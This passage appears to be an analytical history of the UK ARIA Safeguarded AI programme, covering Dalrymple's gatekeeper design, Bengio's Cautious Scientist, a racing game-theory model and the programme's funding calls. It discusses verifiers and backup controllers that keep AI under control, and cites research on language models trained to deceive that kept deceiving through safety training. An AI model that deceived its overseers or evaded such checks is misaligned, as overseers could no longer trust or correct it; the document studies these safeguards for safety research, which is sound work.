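Each director began by describing an opportunity space. ARIA wanted it to be "important if true", neglected for its potential, and ready for new people or money to make a difference. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI*, set out three beliefs, each with a conclusion about research. (ARIA later shortened the title to *Mathematics for Safe AI*.)

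- Future AI will be powerful enough to transform or threaten civilisation, so people will need new technology to certify that it does what they intend.
- AI may exploit situations beyond human experience, so testing will be too unreliable for certification, and mathematical proof might serve instead.
- People will eventually be able to build auditable models of everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on, so work on these models should start now.

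The last belief is close to the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis from his 2022 forum post. Further down he was more cautious. He wrote that formally verifying fully general AI "may be impossible", but that AI could probably help people specify ambitious tasks and find certifiable solutions to them. As evidence of neglect, he reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to proof or formal methods.

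The reading list is good evidence of where the idea came from. Tegmark and Omohundro's manifesto is second among the main sources, and the longer bibliography links to Kolly and Segerie's explanation of Dalrymple's plan on LessWrong. By early 2024 at the latest, ARIA, a UK public body, was therefore sending readers to a forum post about the Open Agency Architecture. ARIA also invited comments of up to two pages, and Dalrymple promised that "we will read anything you send".

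Dalrymple then held a workshop in December 2023. According to ARIA's corporate plan, *The edge of the possible* (2024), such workshops last a day or two. Invited experts challenge a director's thinking, and the director then works their comments into the programme. Dalrymple brought five questions and the participants added seven, all of them about mathematics. One was whether proofs that each part of a system is safe can be combined into a proof about the whole, which matters for systems with thousands of parts, such as an electricity grid. None was about whether a world model could be accurate enough for the proof to mean much. The participants may have argued about that at the workshop, but the questions he published were about how to carry out the plan.

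Dalrymple published his programme thesis in February 2024 and invited comments. By his own account, the comments had one definite effect on the next version. People had worried about whether anyone could apply the research, so he sensibly moved the first call for applications from last to second in the timetable, without changing the idea itself. Future users could then say what they needed before others had built the tools.

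ARIA's leadership team decided on each programme, with advice from independent expert reviewers. The board was responsible for making sure that ARIA had a sound process and followed it. Ministers and DSIT officials had no part in this process.

ARIA did not name the reviewers in its account of the process, although their advice probably mattered a good deal. Its annual report lists Gur and three other executives: a finance chief from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a chief of staff from a health technology firm, and a chief product officer who had founded a women's health start-up. If these four made up the leadership team, it appears to have had no specialist in AI or formal verification.

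Gur's attitude to risk would also have helped. He told PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed* that he wanted directors to be afraid of failing to shape a programme ambitious enough to make "a transformative difference" if it worked, rather than of missing their objectives.

In a list of planned procurement from the end of March 2024, ARIA (2024) put the programme's budget at "circa £30-50M" for 10 to 20 projects, but the sum at launch was £59 million. ARIA gave the same range for its robotics programme, so the range may have been a standard placeholder.

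After approving the programme, ARIA still had to decide who would receive the money. Under its *Project review and selection process* (2024), applicants sent a concept paper of no more than three pages and then a full proposal. A director with a real or apparent conflict of interest could not see the proposal concerned, and another director took over.

### What Dalrymple kept and what he changed

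Most of the machinery from the Open Agency Architecture is still there in the thesis, but the first use for it is much smaller.

| Part of the plan | Open Agency Architecture, 2022–23 | Programme thesis, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate aim | End the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI | Demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field |
| World model | One model covering chemistry and everything built on it | Models of the "task-relevant aspects" of the world, in a shared language |
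| Harm | Breaches of boundaries, such as the one around a person's body | Whatever the people affected by a particular system agree to rule out |
| Proof | A verifier checks the policy, with AI guiding the search | The same, with a small trusted program checking the certificate |
| Decision to deploy | The parties bargain and then vote | Stakeholders bargain and make a "go/no-go" decision |

The biggest addition was an economic case. Dalrymple wanted to show that a gatekeeper could outperform existing operations in a field where its full use would be worth billions of pounds. His examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, running clinical trials and allocating 5G radio channels. In its launch announcement, ARIA noted that balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion in 2022/23, so even a small improvement could save a lot.

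His summary of the thesis still mentions the larger aim of reducing the danger from "rogue AIs", and he hoped that the early applications would lead to systems able to defend humanity against them. But the phrase "acute risk period", which he had used in 2022 to state the purpose of the whole plan, now appears only in a graph caption and an appendix. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory he had once wanted the world model to use, also appears mainly in a footnote and an appendix, as one of several ways to handle Knightian uncertainty.

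This rewriting made the programme easier to judge, because a grid operator can tell whether a controller saves money and maintains the power supply. Nobody could have known within four years whether Dalrymple had ended the acute risk period. However, success with the grid would be weak evidence for the larger plan, since a grid is far simpler than the world in which a rogue AI would act.

### How the gatekeeper works

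The gatekeeper in the thesis has three AI components, and developers would make each by adapting an existing frontier model.

1. A group of models helps experts write the world model and the safety specification. For a grid, they might extract equipment data from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, take equations from scientific papers, and suggest corrections where sources disagree. People review every change.
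2. Another model searches for a proof that the controller keeps the risk below the limit, and produces a certificate for the trusted program to check.
3. A training process turns a powerful model into a controller that is good at the task and also easy to verify. If the verifier finds a case in which the controller fails, that case becomes new training data.

Dalrymple would keep the AI models that write the world model at roughly human level, because people have to understand and audit their work. The proof-searching AI model could be far more capable than any human, since a checker would reject its mistakes.

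Proving in advance that a large neural network is safe in every situation may be too hard, so Dalrymple also proposed checking each action just before the controller takes it. Suppose the controller wants to shut down a power station. The verifier checks whether a simple backup controller could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If so, the shutdown goes ahead. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once, and the previous check has already established that it can make the grid safe from there. Each check covers the time until the next one, so the whole sequence is safe by induction.

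The backup only has to keep the grid safe, so it can be much simpler than the main controller and easier to verify. But it still relies on the world model, and if the model omits a way for a transmission line to fail, the verifier may approve an action the backup can't recover from.

### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple began his argument for proof by pointing out that evaluations can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. He also argued that red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, takes too much human time to expand easily, and that even ingenious people can't try everything. At the launch he told The Next Web that the big AI companies' approaches "rely on finite samples".

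He also doubted that several weak methods would add up to a strong one. His evidence was a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to be deceptive and found that the deception survived safety training. The researchers planted the deception on purpose, so their result does not indicate how often it arises by itself.

Dalrymple's criticisms of testing are mostly right, but the comparison exaggerates the advantage of proof. He criticised tests of general-purpose models, whereas he planned to verify narrow systems. Testing also works better on narrow systems, because engineers know roughly what conditions a system such as a grid controller will meet.

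In the launch announcement, Dalrymple hoped for the kind of assurance people expect from "nuclear power and passenger aviation". Both industries calculate risks from models, as he wanted to do, but they also depend heavily on physical tests, inspections and accident investigations. They are therefore better examples of combining proof with testing than of replacing testing with proof.

### Three claims the programme set out to disprove

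Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and gave each a sceptic's claim to challenge.

The area he called Scaffolding addressed the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. His team would build a tool that experts who aren't mathematicians could use to write models and specifications. Users would also need to be able to connect models, for example by joining an epidemic model to an electricity grid model, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity.

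Early AI researchers had tried to list by hand the kinds of things in the world and their relationships, and Dalrymple thought that such a list would never end. He wanted a language general enough for people and AI to write many different lists. The language would unite nearly 20 existing kinds of model, from differential equations to the language models behind chatbots.

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, notes that, unlike some other safety plans, the approach doesn't require a way to make an AI reveal everything it knows, but researchers still have to "solve ontology". They must decide which things a model should contain and how those things correspond to reality. A flexible language makes these decisions easier to write down and revise, but someone still has to get them right for each application.

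Andrew Dickson went further in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world. He was especially doubtful about guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near future.

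Dalrymple's thesis, though written earlier, includes a partial answer to Dickson's objection, because his guarantee covers a range of starting conditions and doesn't need an exact measurement. This works well for a power grid, where instruments measure voltage and demand continuously. It helps much less with an engineered virus, because a range wide enough to cover what biologists don't know might include so many disasters that no useful proof exists. Dickson could therefore be right about pandemics even if Dalrymple is right about grids.

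The claim for the Machine Learning area was that training a provably safe system would never be economically competitive. The team would have to produce a controller for an important complex system that had a proven limit on risk, outperformed uncertified rivals, and coped better with accidents. It could demonstrate this in simulation. That is a reasonable first test of cost and performance, but it doesn't establish whether the simulation is accurate, which Dickson doubted.

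Dalrymple himself raised another objection to this area, which was that a method for making AI reliably obey any specification would also work for one that harms people. He therefore wanted one organisation in the UK to do this work in secret, with strong cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to make sure the benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks. Mathematicians in the Scaffolding area would publish their work, so that rival companies and countries could eventually check certificates for one another's systems. At the end of the thesis, he asked whether he could attract capable enough people to the UK for the secret part.

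For Applications, the sceptics claimed that nobody would use such systems even if they worked, because ordinary AI would be cheaper and good enough. Dalrymple planned to fund two to four full teams, each in a different industry, and wanted at least one organisation to put a system into real use. He looked for problems that scientists already understood, that were large mainly because they had many parts, and where AI was not being used because it was unreliable. He also required a problem to be "predictable in principle", so that small errors at the start would not swamp the result.

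These are good criteria for an early demonstration, but some of the fields he was exploring fit them badly. One was weather prediction, the standard example of a system in which small errors grow quickly. Another was planning research, where the outcome is unknown almost by definition.

The criteria also limit what a success could show about demand. A hospital or grid operator may pay for proof because it can't use AI otherwise. Most chatbot users already accept that chatbots make mistakes, and Dalrymple named entertainment, media, advertising and sales as businesses where reliability matters less. Selling a certified controller to a grid operator would not show that the leading AI companies would accept the same limits.

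### Whether rivals would cooperate

Even if gatekeepers worked, a company or country might refuse to use them for fear that a rival would skip them and get ahead. Dalrymple tried to show with game theory that a successful programme could change this. In his model, two players each choose a safe design or a mainstream one. Catastrophe scores 0 for both, and winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out well scores 1. He made these assumptions:

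- A mainstream AI leads to catastrophe 50% of the time, and a safe design 0.6% of the time.
- A player who chooses safety while the other races wins only 5% of the time. If both choose alike, each wins half the time.
- The loser keeps 10% of the winner's value if the winner built a mainstream AI that turned out well, but at least 99% if the winner used a safe design.
- Both players discount the future by 5.33% a year, which was the US central bank's interest rate.

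Choosing safety costs money for T years, until it is safe to release AI from its restrictions. During that time, safe systems earn only a fraction α₀ of what unrestricted AI would earn. The share of total value that a player keeps is then

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533

Dalrymple marked three points on a graph of T against α₀ to show how people currently see the safe path, how they would see it after a successful programme, and what would really be true of it then. His formulas give these points the following scores.

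| | Current perception | Perception after success | Reality after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of research needed (T) | 30 | 13 | 10 |
| Competitiveness meanwhile (α₀) | 3% | 6% | 16.9% |
| Share of value kept (α) | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Score if both choose safety | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Score for racing while the other chooses safety | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Score if both race | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
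| Score for choosing safety while the other races | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

As the players currently see it, they do better if both race than if both choose safety, so neither has a reason to want an agreement. After a successful programme, a player who expects the other to choose safety scores 0.53 by also choosing safety and 0.50 by racing. An agreement could then hold, as Dalrymple claimed. The change happens when α passes about 0.51.

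Almost all of the improvement comes from the shorter time. At 13 years, α is just high enough even if safe systems earn nothing in the meantime. At 30 years, raising competitiveness from 3% to 6% lifts α only from 0.23 to 0.26, and both players would still prefer that everyone raced. In the main text, Dalrymple gave the requirements as less than 15 years and more than 5% competitiveness, which is slightly too lenient, since the limit at 5% is about 14 years.

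A Dalrymple text that ARIA adapted for accessibility describes the graph in words, but it contradicts itself by placing the point with 6% competitiveness in a region that supposedly requires at least 50%. Judging by the formulas, the error probably arose because the regions have curved boundaries, and 50% is roughly the competitiveness that players would need if the restrictions never ended. The description also gives 20% for the last point instead of 16.9%, which makes little difference to the scores.

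In the model, cooperation is rational only for a player who is confident enough that the other will cooperate too. A player who expects the other to race still does much better by racing (0.28) than by choosing safety (0.07). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. With the perceptions that Dalrymple hoped to create, a player would need to be about 87% sure that the other would choose safety before doing the same, compared with 57% in the more favourable reality.

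The result also depends heavily on the 50% chance of catastrophe. Dalrymple chose this figure as the least confident assumption when there are only two outcomes, rather than estimating it from evidence. If a player puts the chance below about 47%, racing against a cautious rival is again the better choice under the hoped-for perceptions. Under the more favourable reality, the threshold is about 34%. A government that feared a 20% chance of catastrophe would therefore still race in both cases.

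The result depends heavily on how patient the players are. Dalrymple also considered a case with a discount rate of 1% a year, ten years of research and 16.6% competitiveness, in which an agreement could hold whenever players put the chance of catastrophe above about 9%. The argument is therefore much stronger for a government that cares about the next century than for a company that has to satisfy investors.

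A harder problem is how the programme would change people's minds. The thesis cites no survey for the figures on current perceptions, and it is unclear why a successful grid controller would persuade the leaders of rival powers that the whole task would take 13 years rather than 30. By May 2026, Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, had concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

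### Weaker guarantees in the revised thesis

ARIA published two different texts of the thesis with "v1.1" on the cover. The earlier one is subtitled "constructing guaranteed safety", and the later one "Constructing safety by design". The later text is probably version 1.2. One copy has that number in its file name and was in an August 2024 folder on ARIA's website, and the text cites the May 2024 paper that named guaranteed safe AI.

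In the earlier text, Dalrymple brought forward the call for applications and warned that he might reorganise the Machine Learning area. He reorganised it in the later text, replacing its separate parts with a single large award that had four technical objectives. He also moved the work on how people should agree on acceptable risks into the Scaffolding area, where two to four teams of social scientists would do it openly. A new section proposed joint workshops, working groups and information-sharing with other countries.

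Dalrymple did not mention the new subtitle in his list of changes, but several smaller edits were consistent with it. He had written that the programme's tools would channel AI's potential "not only responsibly, but legibly and verifiably so", and he cut this to "responsibly". He also changed his example of a harm from "Harmed" to "Injured", which is narrower and easier to define. The new subtitle resembles the call for AI that is "safe by design" at the Bletchley roundtable, but engineers had used such phrases for years, and the thesis does not mention the summit.

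The most important change was in what counted as a guarantee. The earlier text required sound bounds, which are Level 9 on the 0-to-10 scale of verifiers. In the later text, Dalrymple lowered the minimum to Level 7 by also accepting estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" if they involved adversarial training.

Suppose a verifier outputs a daily blackout risk of 6 in 100,000. If this is a sound bound, the risk within the model is no higher. If it is an asymptotic estimate, the risk could be 6 in 10,000, over the limit of 1 in 10,000, because the verifier might not have run long enough for the estimate to become accurate.

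The meaning of a certificate was also broadened to include a record of a calculation that uses random numbers. The checker would confirm that the numbers came from a trusted public source and that the computer had followed the method correctly. This would rule out cheating, but a calculation that followed the method could still stop too early.

Dalrymple said he was unsure whether AI could find enough of the proofs he wanted, so the programme would explore both kinds of certificate at once. This was sensible, because exact calculations on a large world model may take impossibly long, but it weakened his case against testing. In the opportunity space, he had criticised AI benchmarks for relying on assumptions that are sound only "in the hypothetical limit of infinite-size test sets". An asymptotic guarantee also holds only in a limit that is never reached in practice. Even with such a guarantee,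 his method would still differ from ordinary testing by using an explicit world model and deliberately searching for the worst case. This might well find dangers that ordinary tests miss, but it would not prove an upper limit on the risk.

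## The advisers who linked ARIA, the Taskforce and the researchers

By early 2024, several people were connected to more than one of the groups dealing with advanced AI. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA and was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. Yoshua Bengio sat on the same board and was working with Dalrymple. These overlapping roles are not evidence that one of them took the idea of provable safety from the researchers to the government.

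### What a carrier of the idea would have to have done

A person should meet four conditions to count as a carrier:

- They had access both to the researchers and to the body that made the decision.
- They left some record of holding the specific proposal or passing it on. General worry about AI isn't enough. The record has to concern a proven limit on harm, or something close to it.
- They acted before the decision that their action is supposed to explain.
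- Something came of it, such as a job, a grant or a change to a document.

ARIA chose Dalrymple in the summer of 2023 or shortly before, and approved his programme by April 2024. Dalrymple brought the ideas to the programme himself, having published the proposal in 2022, joined ARIA and written the thesis that it funded. It is unclear whether anyone else helped him. ARIA is exempt from freedom of information requests, so a lack of public evidence that an adviser helped does not rule it out.

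### Matt Clifford

Clifford had better access than anyone. He had chaired ARIA since July 2022, and TIME reported that he helped design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023 and was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies. He was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit.

In June 2023, the month after ARIA's finalist day, Clifford warned that AI could help people make deadly weapons within two years. He said in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) that the thing to focus on was "how do we make sure that we know how to control these models". This remark did not specify whether control should come from proofs, better tests or stronger filters.

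He was more specific in November, a week after the summit, when MPs asked him what its organisers had meant by safety. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he gave two questions. The first was what powerful systems can do and who should have access to them, and the second was how far a system's actions match what its user intended. Dalrymple's safety specification addresses a different problem, because an AI can do exactly what its user intends and still hurt other people.

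Clifford also told the MPs that governments should do some of the testing of AI models, rather than leave it all to the companies that made them. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, which he thought responsible, but it had no serious rival at the time. He expected competition to push companies to release models sooner, and he said they didn't know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. Dalrymple's criticism went further, because even a tester with plenty of time and access to state secrets can check only a finite sample of cases.

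Clifford gave this evidence 15 days before ARIA published Dalrymple's opportunity space. But the MPs had invited him to talk about the summit, so his answers are a better guide to the government's idea of safety than to what he thought of Dalrymple's idea of it.

Clifford is not known to have said anything before the launch about proving a limit on harm. His job at ARIA didn't require him to, because the board he chaired did not choose the programmes. When ARIA (2024) announced its first call for applications, the executive it quoted was Ilan Gur, who thought a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety". Gur led the team that chose the programmes, so he was the person Dalrymple had to persuade.

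Clifford therefore meets only the condition about access, and his best-documented contacts were with companies rather than with researchers working on proofs. He may still have helped Dalrymple, because a chair who tells the press that nobody knows how to control AI is unlikely to object to a programme about controlling it. But he would have been just as helpful to a programme on evaluations.

Clifford's overlapping roles caused trouble later. On 2 September 2026 it became public that he was joining Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and four days later he decided to resign from ARIA. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told the Commons committee that officials had learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and would not use what he learned at ARIA to help it. He was to stay until 6 November,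 and ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time. The committee's chair said "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The questions were reasonable, but they concerned a job he took more than two years after ARIA launched Safeguarded AI.

### Yoshua Bengio and the Cautious Scientist

Bengio began writing about his own approach to safe AI in May 2023, four months before the government announced his place on the Taskforce's board. He described a fuller version in February 2024, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

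Bengio worried most about an AI that is confidently wrong about harm. Ordinary training tends to leave a neural network with one explanation of its data, even when many others fit equally well. He wanted an AI that keeps track of every plausible explanation and refuses to act if any of them predicts a disaster.

In his scheme, each explanation, or hypothesis, is a computer program H. Before the AI sees any data, it gives H a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Once it has data D, it applies Bayes' rule:

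P(H | D) is proportional to P(H) × P(D | H)

Hypotheses that explain the data badly lose nearly all their weight. When somebody proposes an action a in a situation c, the AI searches for any hypothesis for which

P(H, harm | a, c, D) > t

The left-hand side is the probability that H is true and the action causes harm, and t is a threshold people set in advance. If the AI finds such a hypothesis, it rejects the action.

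Suppose an AI is deciding whether to add a cleaning agent to a reservoir, and the threshold t is 0.001 (all numbers here are invented). Under one hypothesis, which has 99% of the weight, the chance of poisoning people is 1 in 10,000. Under a rival with 1% of the weight, the chance is 90%. A network that had settled on the likelier hypothesis would go ahead. Bengio's rule gives the rival a score of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, nine times the threshold, so the AI refuses.

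The strength of this guarantee depends on q, the weight the AI gives to the truth. If an action passes the check, q times the real chance of harm is at most t, so the real chance of harm is at most t/q. With t at 0.001 and q at one half, that limit is 1 in 500. If q is only 1%, the limit rises to 1 in 10, and if the AI never considered the truth, there is no limit.

Bengio considered this last case the serious danger, because an AI that has missed a true hypothesis may do something terrible with great confidence, whereas one that wrongly keeps a false hypothesis is merely too cautious. His partial remedy was to make sure the AI had considered every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would overlook only what people had also overlooked. Dalrymple's plan has the same gap wherever a world model leaves something out.

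Dalrymple wanted people to audit the world model and agree on a list of harms. Bengio would instead let the AI learn the theories itself and work out what people mean by harm from the whole of human culture, perhaps after a democratic process had clarified which harms matter. Nobody can calculate all these probabilities exactly, so Bengio would train a large neural network to estimate them. The estimates would approach a true upper limit as computing power grew, an asymptotic guarantee that is weaker than the sound bound Dalrymple was then asking for.

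They agreed that it would be best to prove that no dangerous hypothesis exists. Bengio wrote that "my collaborator David Dalrymple" proposed to explore this. Bengio also linked to the programme thesis, which he described as "expected to be funded by the UK government within ARIA".

That remark is the best evidence about any of the advisers. It shows that about six weeks before the launch, Bengio held views close to the proposal, was working with its author, and knew that ARIA would probably fund it. It doesn't show that he had said anything to ARIA, though he could have, and ARIA's leaders might well have listened to a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. But a collaborator would have been an odd choice as one of ARIA's independent reviewers. He was also not the source of the idea, because Dalrymple had published his plan five months before Bengio's first post on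 the subject.

Bengio had the idea and the access to promote it at the Taskforce, but this had no visible result. He may have raised it in a board meeting and found no support.

Bengio took a formal role at ARIA only in August 2024, when he became scientific director of the Safeguarded AI programme, with a particular focus on its Machine Learning and Applications areas (ARIA, *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*, 2024). The programme's revised thesis, probably from the same month, accepted asymptotic guarantees, the kind his method produces. This suggests his influence, but Dalrymple gave a different reason for the change, and the May 2024 paper had already allowed such guarantees.

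Bengio has since continued the work elsewhere, and 80,000 Hours introduced him as scientific director of the organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for an AI that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Bengio and his colleagues worry that training an AI for results can give it goals its designers never specified.

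### How the May 2024 paper came about

The government's list of summit attendees left open whether Dalrymple, Russell or Tegmark had gone to Bletchley Park, but the acknowledgements in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" show that they had. There, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple thank the AI Safety Institute for hosting the summit, where they "obtained common knowledge" of how similar their plans were. They call this "a key causal factor" in the paper. (The Institute opened only on the summit's second day, so they were presumably thanking the government more generally.)

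In game theory, a group has common knowledge of something when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Any of the four could have noticed the resemblance earlier by reading the others' work, and Dalrymple included Tegmark and Omohundro's manifesto in his reading list that same month. At Bletchley, each learned that the others saw it too, which is a better reason to start writing something together than noticing it alone.

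Ben Goldhaber gave a similar account on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He worked at FAR AI, where he helped promising new approaches to AI safety get started. He said the researchers had reached a shared framework "almost independently or to some extent independently", and that he and Nora Ammann then talked to Dalrymple and decided to help. They wanted to establish where the plans agreed, in the hope that more people would join in. The paper drew on a series of workshops.

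Goldhaber and Ammann led the coordination of the paper. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, a researcher at Oxford, were the lead drafters. Six others were core authors, and the remaining nine, including the two coordinators, were contributing authors. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" lists seven central examples of the approach, the oldest from 2020, and at least one of the 17 authors had worked on each. It suggests that the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, was arguably the first system to use the three-part design, with separate parts for modelling the world, specifying a goal and checking the result.

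On the podcast, Ammann called it a position paper about a family of approaches, whose authors had differing views on how to carry them out. Goldhaber accepted the common criticism that applying the method to even one field would take a massive effort. He was more hopeful than the critics because he expected advances in AI to make the work easier and governments and companies to become more willing to attempt it.

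Five of the authors had posts in the UK or later links to ARIA.

| Author | Part in the paper | UK post in May 2024 | Later link to ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple | Lead drafter | ARIA programme director | Technical adviser after handing over the programme |
| Joar Skalse | Lead drafter | University of Oxford | None known |
| Yoshua Bengio | Core author | Adviser to the government; employed in Montreal | Scientific director from August 2024 |
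| Alessandro Abate | Contributing author | University of Oxford | Joint leader of a project ARIA funded |
| Nora Ammann | Coordinator and contributing author | None known | Staff member from 2024, programme director from 2026 |

The other 12 authors listed affiliations outside the UK, mostly American universities, though Christian Szegedy worked for Elon Musk's company xAI. Dalrymple was the only author who listed a government body as his employer.

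The acknowledgements also list Heidy Khlaaf, who had led Trail of Bits' work with the Taskforce, among six people thanked for contributions and feedback. So at least one specialist close to the Taskforce knew the proposal in some detail by mid-2024. Her feedback doesn't show that she endorsed the plan, and there is no sign that she took it to the Institute.

The paper came too late to have influenced ARIA's decision. If anything, ARIA and the government influenced the paper. A government summit brought the researchers together, and an ARIA employee helped draft their paper. ARIA then recruited or funded some of his co-authors.

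Abate's project is SAINT (Safe AI ageNTs). Longterm Wiki (2026), an online database, lists it among the grants for the programme's theory work but gives no amount. Abate was a natural candidate, having published on the automatic design of provably safe controllers since at least 2020. But he had also just written a paper with Dalrymple, the director of the programme that was funding him. It is unclear whether ARIA's conflict-of-interest rules required Dalrymple to hand the proposal to another director.

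### When Ammann joined

Ammann had co-founded the research organisation Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) and had led it since 2021. In July 2024 she announced that she was leaving to become a technical specialist under Dalrymple. She wrote in *New executive team and board* that she had not considered leaving until Dalrymple encouraged her to apply. Goldhaber and Tan Zhi-Xuan, another of the paper's authors, joined her on the new PIBBSS board.

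ARIA later described Ammann as "closely involved in shaping the programme from the start", which sounds earlier than July 2024. By her own account, she took the job after ARIA had published the thesis and launched the programme. The two accounts are consistent if "the start" means the beginning of the funded research, and Ammann dates the programme from mid-2024. She may also have discussed the thesis with Dalrymple while they were working on the paper.

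She and Goldhaber therefore came too late to meet the test for either of ARIA's decisions. They organised researchers around an idea that ARIA had already adopted, and hoped governments would take it further. Asked on the podcast whether the framework could become a basis for regulation, Ammann said "I think so", then added that there was at least hope for that. She compared it to car safety rules, which set a minimum standard but let manufacturers choose the shape and colour.

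### The charge of effective altruist capture

In the autumn of 2023, journalists raised a different concern about some of these advisers, that people linked to effective altruism had gained too much influence over British AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. Its reputation had suffered from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of its best-known donors.

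Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) published findings from The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, two days before the summit. It also directed readers to a Politico story about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's plans. Its main claims were about money and friendships:

- Clifford's investment company, Entrepreneur First, had raised money from two co-founders of DeepMind, including Demis Hassabis, whom the government quoted when it announced the summit.
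- Bengio's institute in Montreal had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016.
- David Krueger, who helped plan the Taskforce's research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies.
- Paul Christiano, of the advisory board, had been an adviser to Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, and was living with its executive director when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. The director later advised Christiano's own research centre, which became one of the Taskforce's partners.

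The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) argued that the people behind the policy were too close to big technology companies and were neglecting present harms such as biased algorithms, monopolies and election disinformation. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) declared, "The weirdos have captured Westminster," and blamed fringe beliefs backed by Silicon Valley billionaires.

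The official replies were mostly about procedure. In a press release on 18 October, the government made Hogarth and DSIT responsible for identifying and dealing with his conflicts of interest, and the Taskforce's first progress report promised that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy. Byline Times asked DSIT what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but DSIT did not answer.

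Clifford responded more fully to the charge of neglecting present harms in his answers to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He said that he rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, that he counted unacceptable bias as a safety risk, and that the summit had held sessions on bias, discrimination and misinformation. He was right about the agenda, but the critics had a point about priorities, because the main new agreement he described was about testing models for the most extreme risks.

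Little of this bears on provable safety. Byline Times didn't mention Dalrymple, formal verification or world models. The research centre it connected to Christiano was known in government for the evaluation work of ARC Evals. If the movement's money and friendships did influence the Taskforce, they probably pushed it towards testing, which may help explain why it left proofs out.

The criticism is stronger when applied to the idea's origins. Dalrymple had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and for Survival and Flourishing, and a sceptic could fairly say that he developed his plan among people who shared his fear of an AI catastrophe, some of whom had money to spend on preventing one. But calling this capture would require evidence that a donor or a leading figure in the movement influenced ARIA's selection from nearly 400 applicants, and none has emerged. The complaint about present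 harms is also weaker here, because the first uses Dalrymple proposed were practical, such as balancing electricity grids.

ARIA's appointments after the launch would be a better target for criticism. Within four months, it had taken on two of Dalrymple's recent co-authors, one of whom later succeeded him as director. Some of this was unavoidable in a field with so few specialists, and everyone involved was plainly qualified. But outsiders can't check who else ARIA considered for those posts, or who recused themselves when it filled them.

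## What ARIA paid for, and how the plan changed by 2026

When Dalrymple opened the programme's first call on 11 April 2024, he put mathematics first because most of his thesis depended on progress in it. Over the next year ARIA also invited industrial users, social scientists, software developers and machine-learning researchers to apply. By the end of 2026 it had dropped the machine-learning part, appointed a new director and turned to cybersecurity.

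### The calls

ARIA ran the programme as a series of competitions. It planned the applications work in two phases, with £5.4 million for the first and £8.4 million for the second (ARIA, 2024). ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists two calls that closed in April 2025, one for software tools and one for teams that wanted to plan a new machine-learning organisation.

| Call | Date | Money offered | Awards | Who ARIA wanted |
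|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Opened 11 April 2024 | Up to £3.5 million, then an estimated £1.9 million | 22 (ARIA expected 10 to 16) | Mathematicians and computer scientists |
| Applications, first phase | Closed 2 October 2024 | £5.4 million | 9 by April 2025 (ARIA expected 10) | Product developers and users in safety-critical industries |
| Tooling | Closed 9 April 2025 | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 expected | Software developers |
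| Machine learning, first phase | Closed 30 April 2025 | £1 million | Up to 5 | Teams to plan an organisation |
| Machine learning, second phase | Opened 25 June 2025 | £18 million | None | One UK non-profit |
| Applications, second phase | Never opened | £8.4 million | None | 2 to 4 fields, each with a product to deploy |
| Cybersecurity | Opened 20 May 2026 | £20 million, later £22 million | 8 | Small teams of software, security and proof specialists |

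According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the tooling projects were to last 27 or 30 months, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. A separate call invited economists, lawyers and other social scientists to work on how people could govern the systems the programme produced.

### Who received the theory money

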